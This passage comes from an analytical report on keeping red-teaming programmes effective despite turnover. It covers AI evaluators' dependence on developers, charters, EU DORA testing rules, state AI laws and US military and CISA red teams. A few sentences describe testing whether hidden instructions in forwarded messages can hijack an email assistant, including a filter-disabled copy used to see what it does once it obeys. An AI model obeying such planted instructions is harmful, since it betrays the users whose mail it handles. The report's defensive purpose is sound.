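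METR's reviews depend on this kind of private knowledge. For one review, Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR's notes and experience would become less useful as Anthropic changed its models, even if every evaluator stayed.

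Outsiders also lose knowledge when their contacts inside the company leave, and those who rely on a few well-informed employees then have to find new ones. The blogger reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may also make other staff more cautious about talking to outsiders.

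Outside bodies often recruit from the laboratories they test. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Irregular's two founders came from Google's research department and IBM. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. These examples don't measure how often people move, but they suggest that laboratories and evaluators compete for some of the same people. When METR hires a laboratory's best tester, the laboratory loses that person's skills and the total number of skilled testers stays the same.

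Money could increase that number if evaluators used it to train newcomers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it access to their models and free use of them, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. Refusing payment makes METR more independent of developers, but it still needs their permission to do much of its work.

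A company can check how much it depends on a supplier by asking its own staff to repeat one of the supplier's tests, using only the material the contract lets the company keep. If they can't run the test, or can't tell which results are serious, the company would lose that ability when the contract ended. The next contract could require the supplier to hand over the test environment, the full transcripts and the reasons for its scores. It could also require that two people at the supplier know the company's system, with the company paying for the time they need to learn it.

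## Charters, qualification rules and legal duties

Outside evaluators can work inside OpenAI and Anthropic only with the companies' permission, and an internal red team often depends on an executive's permission. Formal rules can turn that permission into a right. A company can write the rules into a charter, which sets out the red team's powers, or a government can write them into law.

### What a charter can replace

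A charter for the team that tests the email assistant could guarantee much of what a good sponsor provides:

- The team has money for six testers for two years, and only the board can reduce it.
- The head of the team reports to the board's risk committee, which also decides that person's pay.
- Testers get each new version at least four weeks before launch, with the same access as its engineers.
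- The product manager answers every severe finding in writing within ten working days, either giving a date for the repair or explaining why the company will accept the risk.
- The company doesn't launch while a severe finding is unrepaired, unless the chief executive signs an exception and sends it to the board.

These clauses depend on one another. A protected budget can pay for six testers, but they will have almost no time to test the assistant if the team receives it two days before launch.

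Requiring managers to answer red-team reports in writing can change their incentives. As an invented example, suppose delaying a product to repair a flaw would cost its manager a $20,000 bonus, and she expects to have changed jobs before anyone exploits the flaw. Ignoring the report costs her nothing. But if she has to sign a statement accepting the risk, and thinks an attack would then cost her $100,000 in pay and prospects, she gains from repairing the flaw once she puts the chance of an attack above 20%. She could still try to protect herself with a vague answer, so the charter should require her to say what evidence would change her mind.

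The company can also tally the outcomes of the team's findings. If managers accepted the risk in 19 of last year's 20 severe cases, the team has little influence even though it gets written answers.

A charter helps a red-teaming programme more when its sponsor leaves than when the whole leadership loses interest, because the people who approved the charter can usually amend it. Requiring a board vote makes the charter harder to amend, and a legal duty makes it harder still.

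### Presenting and answering dissent

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, already sets formal rules for the reports that American intelligence analysts write for officials. Analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses" and name signs that would make each one more or less likely. They must also explain how their main judgements differ from earlier ones.

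Under a similar rule, staff who recommended releasing the email assistant would have to discuss whether strangers could hijack it. They would also have to name a result, such as one forwarded message in 200 tries, that would make them withdraw the recommendation.

Several permanent arrangements support the directive. Each agency must review its reports against the standards, train its analysts in them every year, and appoint someone to handle complaints. ODNI also has an ombuds, a senior official who confidentially hears concerns about bias or political pressure and holds no other post there. The post and its duties remain if the ombuds resigns.

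Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, credits the directive with making agencies document why they set alternatives aside, but the directive doesn't expressly require that. Analysts must assess alternatives and acknowledge significant contrary information, but they don't have to explain why they rejected each alternative, and the officials who read the reports don't have to reply.

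Gerber's own proposal for military planning would go further. Red teams would present their findings to commanders, and planners would have to write down their reasons for setting any aside. In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command, which plans American operations in the Middle East. She says the team questioned whether Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. Planners acknowledged both doubts, but they had no clear process for turning them into formal contingency plans and no duty to show them to decision-makers.

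Both warnings look good in hindsight, since the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad held power until the end of 2024. But Gerber chose the examples afterwards, from her own team's work. A duty to give reasons might not have changed the plans, because planners could have written "unlikely" and carried on, but it would have left a record that their successors could check against events.

### How EU financial firms test live systems

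Probably the most detailed legal regime for red teaming applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers work out who would want to attack the firm, then imitate those attackers against its live systems while nearly all its staff are unaware of the test.

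The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The regulator tells the firm to start a test. Within three months the firm names someone to lead it, and within six it submits a scope that its board has approved.
2. Outside specialists research likely attackers, typically for about four weeks, and the firm selects at least three attack scenarios.
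3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report their progress every week.
4. The testers write their report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks the defenders write their own, and the two sides replay the attack together.
5. Once the regulator has accepted the reports, the firm has eight weeks to send it a summary and a repair plan.

A new chief executive who dislikes red teaming can't cancel these requirements. For every finding, the remediation plan must state the cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, who is responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. This is a much stronger duty to respond to findings than anything in Directive 203.

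The rules also preserve some of what testers learn. The testers' report must include failed attacks as well as successful ones, and defenders can ask the attackers during the replay why they acted as they did. The regulator has a manager and at least one alternate for each test, so the test can continue if one of them leaves.

If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them what the Commission calls a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them continue to the next stage. A tester who couldn't get a hidden instruction past the email assistant's filter might receive a copy of the assistant with the filter turned off, to find out what it does once it obeys the instruction. The results would then depend less on whether the team happened to include someone good at beating filters.

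AI companies could copy much of this, but the timetable would be difficult. Twelve weeks is far longer than the 48 to 72 hours Irregular usually had for a set of evaluations, and a company might want to release a model before the test finished. The EU tests also have no effect on release, because they take place on systems already in use. DORA does require central counterparties and securities depositories to check new software for vulnerabilities before deploying it, but that is a simpler assessment. An AI law would need its own rule about which findings stop a launch.

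### Five years of experience

Despite these procedures, the EU still relies heavily on experienced people. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments and must supply five references. The regulator can stop a firm from hiring testers who don't meet these requirements. DORA also requires testers to hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct.

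Such a rule can make a supplier more dependent on one person. Suppose a small firm has three testers, with six, three and two years' experience. If the most experienced one resigns, the other two may know how to run the next test, but the firm can't offer a qualifying team until it hires someone else with five years' experience. Under the rule, its truck factor is one. The European Commission allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances if the client takes and records steps to reduce the extra risk.

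A five-year minimum would also be hard to apply to AI. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the start of 2023, so hardly anyone could have had five years' experience by late 2026. A law could count experience in ordinary computer security, but that wouldn't show whether someone knows what to try after a chatbot refuses. Even a two-year minimum would have excluded more than half of the testers and coworkers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China.

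Years of experience may be a poor guide to skill, as Edmundson and colleagues found with code reviewers. But those reviewers searched briefly for a fixed set of flaws. Experience probably matters more for managing a 12-week attack on a bank's live systems, partly because a careless tester could crash them.

A financial firm can use its own staff as testers if the regulator approves and has verified that the firm has enough dedicated resources. The internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, and the firm must have a policy for training them. Before approving the team, the regulator must consider the standards for external testers, including years of experience.

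Every internal tester must also have worked for the firm, or for a technology supplier in the same group, for the previous 12 months. If one member of a three-person team leaves, a recruit from outside can't take part in a test for a year. An engineer who moves from another department can join immediately, so firms that rotate staff through the red team can replace testers sooner.

Firms that use their own testers must bring in external ones every three tests. If a firm tests once every three years, nine years could pass between external teams, though regulators can demand more frequent tests. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant. Banks that the EU classes as significant may use only external testers.

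### What American states require of AI developers

AI developers publish frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks. These frameworks are company promises, but Illinois has passed a law that will make them enforceable. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it from January 2028. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and how its internal governance ensures that it carries out its processes.

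The law doesn't set a minimum number of testers, amount of experience or length of test. One company could promise that three testers from outside the product team will spend four weeks attacking every release. Another could promise to consult experts where appropriate. An auditor could easily catch the first company breaking its promise, but the second has promised almost nothing, so the law may encourage companies to be vague.

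Also from 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. An evaluator like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, might therefore struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor.

The audit covers compliance with the law and doesn't require the auditor to attack a model. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. This is close to checking whether a red team has an effective sponsor. An auditor who found that product managers had overruled the head of safety in every dispute would have good reason to report it.

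Auditing firms must show competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in the safety of advanced models. A firm whose only two specialists had just resigned could still claim that experience. The EU rule is stricter here because it applies to the people who will do the test.

Developers may also restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from copying or removing documents. This protects secrets but leaves more of what auditors learn in their memory. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, which preserves the auditor's conclusions but not necessarily the observations behind them.

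Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few auditors to qualify at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience. The law firm puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, which may be less than the cost of delaying a launch. Bad publicity could matter more, since the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days.

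The law also protects employees who assess the risk of serious incidents from retaliation if they report certain dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. Some red-team testers could therefore raise concerns without going through the product team, and no executive could take that option away. However, the law mostly covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an assistant that leaks one user's email would not normally qualify.

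Other states require less. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither this act nor California's similar law requires an independent audit. Both laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and Latham & Watkins considers this a commitment that companies define for themselves.

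On September 9, 2026, California also enacted a law on registering AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The journalist Richard Ramos reports that it creates a state registry, and that a second law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits. An early version of the registration bill would have enrolled auditors and set minimum standards for any AI audits that state laws require, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A registry could make auditors easier to find and compare, but a company would need to hire one only if another law required an audit.

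### Credentials, documents and capability

Most of these rules check what people have written or what they have done before. Only the EU's live test requires anyone to attack a system.

| Rule | What somebody checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Whether reports discuss alternatives | Officials ignore them |
| EU experience rules | Years worked, references and past assignments | An experienced team finds nothing new |
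| EU live test | Whether testers can reach agreed targets | Nobody chose the target that matters |
| EU repair plan | Whether the firm has answered each finding | The repair stops only the original attack |
| Illinois audit | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | The framework asks for too little testing |

Even the live test checks the testers only indirectly. If they reach none of their targets, the bank may have excellent defences or the testers may be weak. A regulator could tell which is true by planting flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. The Pentagon's accreditation of whole red teams is closer to this than a rule about individual CVs is.

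Even a small test with planted flaws can distinguish strong teams from weak ones. Suppose a regulator plants ten equally difficult flaws and requires a team to find eight. A team that usually finds 90% of such flaws would pass about 93% of the time, and one that usually finds half would pass about 5% of the time. The regulator would need new flaws for every test and people skilled enough to invent them, so the scheme would move some of the dependence on experts from the company to the regulator.

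### Do mandates lead to minimal compliance?

Critics of mandates argue that a company required to test will do as little as the law allows. One example is the Chinese e-commerce company whose engineer said it aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry. Ontario's hospitals may be another, since they adopted surgical checklists under government pressure without a clear fall in deaths. Gerber quotes a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organisations often adopt red teaming "for optics". A legal minimum could even reduce testing if a company that used to spend 20 weeks on it decides that 12 must be enough.

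The reply is that minimal testing is better than none, which is what a company may do when its sponsor leaves. Suppose a red team finds ten severe flaws in a year when it has a sponsor and none in a year when it doesn't, and it has a sponsor 70% of the time. It finds seven a year on average. If a mandate guarantees enough testing to find four flaws in the other years, the average rises to:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

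The mandate could also reduce the number of flaws the team finds in years with a sponsor. The team would still find more flaws overall than it would without the mandate, as long as it found more than about 8.3 in a year with a sponsor, a drop of up to 17%. Critics therefore need to show that mandates significantly weaken testing at companies that would have done more, or that minimal tests find almost nothing, and not just that some companies do the minimum.

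The case for mandates is strongest where companies change leaders often and the required test involves a real attack. If the law requires only documents, an audit could easily find none of the four flaws in the example, and that clean result might give executives a reason to cut the red team.

Evidence from the EU will take time. The detailed rules came into force in July 2025, and tests can be up to three years apart, so few firms will have been through two before the end of the decade. Regulators could then compare firms that changed leadership between tests with firms that didn't, looking at how many severe findings each firm repaired and how many came back.

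Legal duties can disappear too. The 2023 US executive order that defined AI red teaming lasted only until the next administration rescinded it. A statute is harder to repeal, but it still needs a regulator with enough money and skilled staff to notice when a company's tests have become a formality.

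## What happened to institutional red teams in the US government

The US government has run institutional red teams for more than twenty years, so its record gives some idea of how well they survive when people leave and leaders lose interest. The Army opened a school that taught people to challenge plans, and closed it 17 years later. The Pentagon still has certified teams that attack its computer networks, but many of their most experienced members have left. The civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, ended contracts for similar work in 2025.

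### The Army's school

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reviewed the mistakes in their plans. Gerber lists several, including too much faith in Iraqi security forces and a failure to foresee how purging Saddam Hussein's party could feed an insurgency. In 2004 the Army began teaching red teaming at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Students there learned to challenge plans rather than attack systems, so the school is only loosely comparable to most AI red teams.

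The school wrote down much of what it taught. The ninth version of UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* lists 48 tools and techniques. One is the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why. Another, "four ways of seeing", compares how each side sees itself and the other. More than 20 staff taught the courses and maintained the handbook.

Graduates received a skill code, 7J, which the Army also attached to posts that needed a trained red-teamer. Within a decade, many combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as space) had adopted similar methods, and joint doctrine encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review.

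All this protected the school well against ordinary turnover. The Army had six chiefs of staff between 2004 and 2021, and the school kept teaching under all of them, for longer than most AI companies have existed.

The Army's red-team school closed after losing its funding. Oren (2026) says in *Maximize Your Returns* that the Army withdrew the money in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities. *Forbes* had reported the plan a year earlier. According to Gerber, the Army named no successor, which left red-team education scattered across other military schools and online modules.

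The saving was tiny for an organisation that spends well over $150 billion a year, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the closure. Small programmes can be easy to cut because few senior people will fight for them. The handbook quotes General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, saying that every assumption must be challenged, but he had moved to a higher post by the time the plan to close the school became public. That fits Zenko's view that sponsors' interest comes and goes, though there is no evidence that Milley would have saved the school if he had stayed.

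### What the Army kept

The parts of the system disappeared at different times:

| Part | What happened to it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| School | Closed in 2021 | Nothing |
| Handbook | Still on an Army website, but the school that revised it has gone | Teach techniques to people who look for it |
| 7J skill code | Still attached to posts in 2024 | Show where the Army wanted a trained person |
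| Army posts | 235 in September 2024, with division-level posts removed a year later | Give whoever holds one a reason to attend planning |
| Doctrine | Still includes red teams | Give a willing commander authority to use one |
| Teams that questioned their own command's plans | Discontinued at many commands | Nothing |
| Skill | Survives in former students and, informally, perhaps in some units | Help the planners who work with them |

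Oren describes a search of the Army's personnel system that found the 235 posts across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve, which together have nearly a million soldiers. The search counted posts, not trained people, and by then the school had been closed for almost three years.

The Army could steadily lose skill without its list of posts changing. Suppose trained people held all 235 posts when the school closed, and 15% of them left each year without trained replacements. After three years, 144 would remain (235 × 0.85³), and after eight years only 64, but the personnel system would still show 235 posts. The 15% is invented, and some replacements may have learned the methods elsewhere, so the Army would need to count qualified people to know how many remain.

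In September 2025 the Army removed its red-team posts from its divisions, which have about 20,000 soldiers each. Garri Hendell reported this in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. Oren's count is from a year earlier, so the total is probably lower now.

Doctrine has lasted longer, perhaps because it costs almost nothing to keep. The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages. Planners are supposed to include a red team when they test a plan in a wargame, but Oren argues that there are too few trained people to make a real difference.

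### Why the Army lost interest

Hendell thinks support for red teams declined because the Army's main task changed. Fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan forced units to deal with unfamiliar cultures and enemies who kept changing their methods, so commanders valued people who questioned assumptions. The Army then returned to preparing for large battles against other armies. He adds that red teams had little to do at home bases, where units mostly train towards clear goals.

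Red teaming appears 61 times in the Marine Corps's planning manual, by Oren's count. The Marines fought in the same wars as the Army, so they should have lost interest too if the change of task explains everything. The count is only weak evidence against Hendell's explanation, because the Army's doctrine also outlasted its school, and the Marines may have kept the text after losing interest.

Gerber puts more weight on inconvenience. Planners with tight deadlines tend to choose whatever seems plausible and least contentious, and a red team slows them down. During her time at US Central Command, she saw commanders struggle with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognised it as valid. Many commands later kept "red cells", which play the enemy, but dropped the standing teams that questioned the command's reasoning.

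That difference suggests money and time weren't the only problems, because a shortage of either should have hurt both kinds of team. It fits Gerber's explanation, since a team that plays the enemy doesn't have to tell a general that the plan makes no sense. It also fits Hendell's, because an army preparing for large battles has use for people who imitate the enemy.

The school's methods may also have been part of the problem. In *On Red Team's Closure*, a former student who blogs as logos52 calls the decision to close it "100% justified". The blogger still values the training but says many of its tools needed weeks of workshops and skilled facilitators, which would suit a permanent think tank better than busy leaders. According to the blogger, using these tools often slowed decisions and made leaders hesitate over events nobody could foresee.

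The blogger logos52 would have kept about a fifth of the school rather than close it or leave it unchanged. logos52 would have cut the course's section on self-awareness to a 30-minute writing exercise and replaced the long checklists with quick drills. The blogger also argues that language models can now produce dozens of good criticisms of a plan in minutes, so the scarce skill is judging which ones matter.

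This is one anonymous person's opinion, and the post doesn't compare decisions made with and without the school's methods. But graduates usually have reason to defend their training, so a graduate's criticism of its length is more credible. The argument about AI is a weaker case for closing the school. If judgement is now the scarce skill, the Army needs some way to teach it, and the blogger's own plan still includes teaching critical thinking.

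Oren doubts that AI can replace human red teams. He cites a trial in which Marine Corps reservists used ChatGPT as the red team in a wargame. Its recommendations looked impressive at first but didn't form a coherent strategy. An officer published the account of the trial in 2023, and models have improved so much since then that it is little evidence of what they could do now.

### Proposals to bring it back

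Oren wants the Army to reopen a formal school and attach the 7J code to important planning posts in divisions, brigades and battalions. Officers would do red-team work as an extra duty, which limits the cost because the Army would not need many new staff. But a planner who already has a full-time job may not have much time to question the plan.

Oren's historical examples support the way of thinking more than they support the school. He credits careful study of the enemy for the quick American success in Panama in 1989, and for the deception that kept German troops away from Normandy in 1944, but both happened long before the school opened. He also thinks that red teams could have prevented American planners from misjudging what would bring victory in Iraq. Perhaps they could have, but they would have had to identify the mistake before the war and persuade commanders to listen.

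Gerber doesn't want simply to restore the old system. She makes four proposals:

- Every planner would learn to test assumptions. Beginners might need only a two-hour module, while senior planners would get more.
- Commands that constantly revise high-stakes plans, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would have permanent red teams. Others could bring in reviewers during major exercises.
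- Each review of a plan would include a compulsory check of its main assumptions.
- Forecasts would prompt extra checks. If forecasters became less confident that an allied government would survive, for example, planners would have to look again at any plan that relied on it.

This would spread the work across many people, so closing one office could not end it. Like the blogger's plan, it would also make red teaming part of everyday planning. But a two-hour module may only teach people to fill in a form. Somebody who has never argued against a superior's plan may record its assumptions accurately and still not notice which one is wrong.

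Gerber sensibly says that the military should study which approach works best in each command before it invests, since neither she nor Oren measures whether American plans became worse after 2021. A researcher could take plans from before and after the closure, hide their dates, and ask reviewers which important assumptions the planners had failed to state or test. Until someone does this, the closure is good evidence that a formal institution can lose its support, but not that losing the institution did any harm.

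### Certified teams that attack networks

The Pentagon's cyber red teams are a better comparison for AI laboratories, because they attack working systems. Under a DoD instruction issued in January 2024, the National Security Agency certifies the teams and US Cyber Command accredits them to operate across the department's networks. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) reports that the instruction closed gaps in how the Pentagon governed the teams.

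Much of the public evidence about these teams comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which advises the defence secretary on realistic testing and reports to Congress every year. Congress also directed it to assess how well American forces could carry out their missions under cyberattack, a programme that began in fiscal 2003 and was still running 20 years later.

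In the year to September 2023, the programme assessed nine combatant commands and four military services. But DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that red teams had lost many of their intermediate and expert testers over the previous several years. Replacing them would take many years and much more money.

DOT&E says experts leave because private companies offer better pay and opportunities, and because demand for their time keeps growing. The two causes could reinforce each other, since each departure leaves more work for the remaining experts and gives them another reason to go.

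Certification did not prevent these losses. DOT&E already described the teams as certified in fiscal 2023, and the following January's instruction dealt with governance rather than salaries. A common standard should make it easier for one team to cover for another, but it doesn't make government salaries competitive.

The shortage continued after the new instruction. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the Pentagon needs more trained cyber red teams to meet rising demand, and that the teams must be fully staffed. It also calls for more expertise in subjects such as cloud computing and the use of AI in cyberattack and defence. Congress had requested a review and plan for cyber red teams, which the report lists as complete even though the staffing needs remain.

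These reports don't show how much of the shortage comes from departures. Suppose the Pentagon has 100 operators and needs 100. If 20 leave without being replaced while demand grows to 140, it will be 60 short, but it would have been 40 short even if nobody had left. Vacancy counts are also a poor measure of skill, because replacing 20 experts with 20 beginners wouldn't change them.

### Whether the teams became weaker

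DOT&E warned in fiscal 2023 that the shortages would lead to poor preparation for war and weapons that could not survive an attack. That was a prediction, not a measurement of what the teams could no longer do. DOT&E also pays for red teams to take part in exercises and was asking for more resources, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

Some of its evidence is more encouraging. In the same year, DOT&E expanded a programme of long-running attacks to include three certified teams, which supported seven combatant commands. An ordinary exercise lasts a week or two, but one of these operations lasted about six months, which gave testers time to search quietly for weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. DOT&E also developed new attacks on cloud systems, AI and equipment that receives radio signals. A declining workforce can still do new things, especially if managers assign its best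 people to the most important work.

The results of the attacks are harder to interpret. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that red teams were already finding the Pentagon's networks harder to break into in fiscal 2018. DOT&E welcomed the improvement but thought potential adversaries were improving at least as fast. In fiscal 2023 it again found better outer defences at several commands, where defenders more often stopped red teams before they reached their goals.

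Better defences are a more likely explanation for this result than weaker attackers, though either would have produced it. The red teams still generally succeeded once they got past the outer defences, which would be surprising if they had lost most of their skill. DOT&E also gives each command recommendations after a test, and says that commands almost always do better on the next one. The red teams may still have lost some skill, which stronger defences would make harder to detect.

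The fiscal 2025 figures are also hard to interpret. DOT&E judged 6 of 12 weapons and other military systems able to survive attack, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason systems failed, so less capable red teams could have contributed to the better score, but so could better systems or chance. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more of the 12 would pass about 12% of the time.

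The Pentagon has tried to rely less on the experts it still has. DOT&E brings together top-level operators from certified teams, national laboratories, universities and companies to help other red teams. Testers on long operations pass their access on to the teams that run the exercises, so those teams don't have to break in again. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E also began a project to automate some of the red teams' work.

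These red teams draw on a shared group, so they may come to depend on the same few people. Demand for that group grew during fiscal 2023, and DOT&E expected it to keep growing.

The Pentagon kept its cyber teams, their certification, their funding and their access to real networks, but many of the most skilled operators left. This is almost the reverse of what happened in the Army. A legal mandate and steady demand seem to have protected the programme itself. An AI company with a strong charter could also keep its programme but lose its most skilled testers if they can earn much more elsewhere.

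### Cuts at the office that reports the problem

DOT&E has since lost capacity itself. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered a reorganisation, and the office abolished its most senior deputy director posts, among other changes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes simplified some processes but reduced the office's ability to oversee testing. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

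According to DOT&E's annual report, another Pentagon organisation ran a cyber test of the department's cloud-based office software in August 2025, and DOT&E was too short of staff to send anyone to watch. It planned to read the results later.

The law has required an office like this since 1983, and the defence secretary's order reduced what the office could do without abolishing it. Future reports on red teams may therefore be less reliable, because an office that watches fewer tests will probably notice fewer problems. If the reports stop mentioning shortages, Congress will need to check whether the shortages have ended.

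### CISA's contracts in 2025

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and essential services such as power and water. Its red teams simulate attacks on both. In early 2025, during a wider campaign to reduce federal spending, the agency ended contracts that supplied some of its red team members.

Public accounts conflict. A former contractor said more than 100 people had lost their jobs. CISA replied in March 2025 that it had not laid off its red team and that the team was still operating. It said it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplicated work.

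Both accounts could be accurate if CISA kept its own employees while contractors lost their work. The figure of 100 comes from someone affected by the cuts and may include people who weren't testers. CISA had good reason to reassure the organisations that rely on it, and its statement doesn't establish how much the team could still do. A team of ten employees and 15 contractors could lose every contractor and still be operating, with 40% of its former staff.

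The cuts at CISA suggest that a programme staffed through contractors is easy to shrink quickly. When a contract ends early, testers also have little time to explain unfinished work to the people who remain. The cuts are weak evidence that CISA's leaders had stopped valuing red teams, because the government was cancelling contracts for many kinds of work at the time, and some of CISA's may really have duplicated one another.

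CISA kept a red team, its legal role and its published reports on earlier exercises, but it is unclear how much skill the agency lost. CISA could help settle the question by publishing the number of red-team exercises completed in 2024 and 2025, how long each one lasted, and how many requests it had to refuse.
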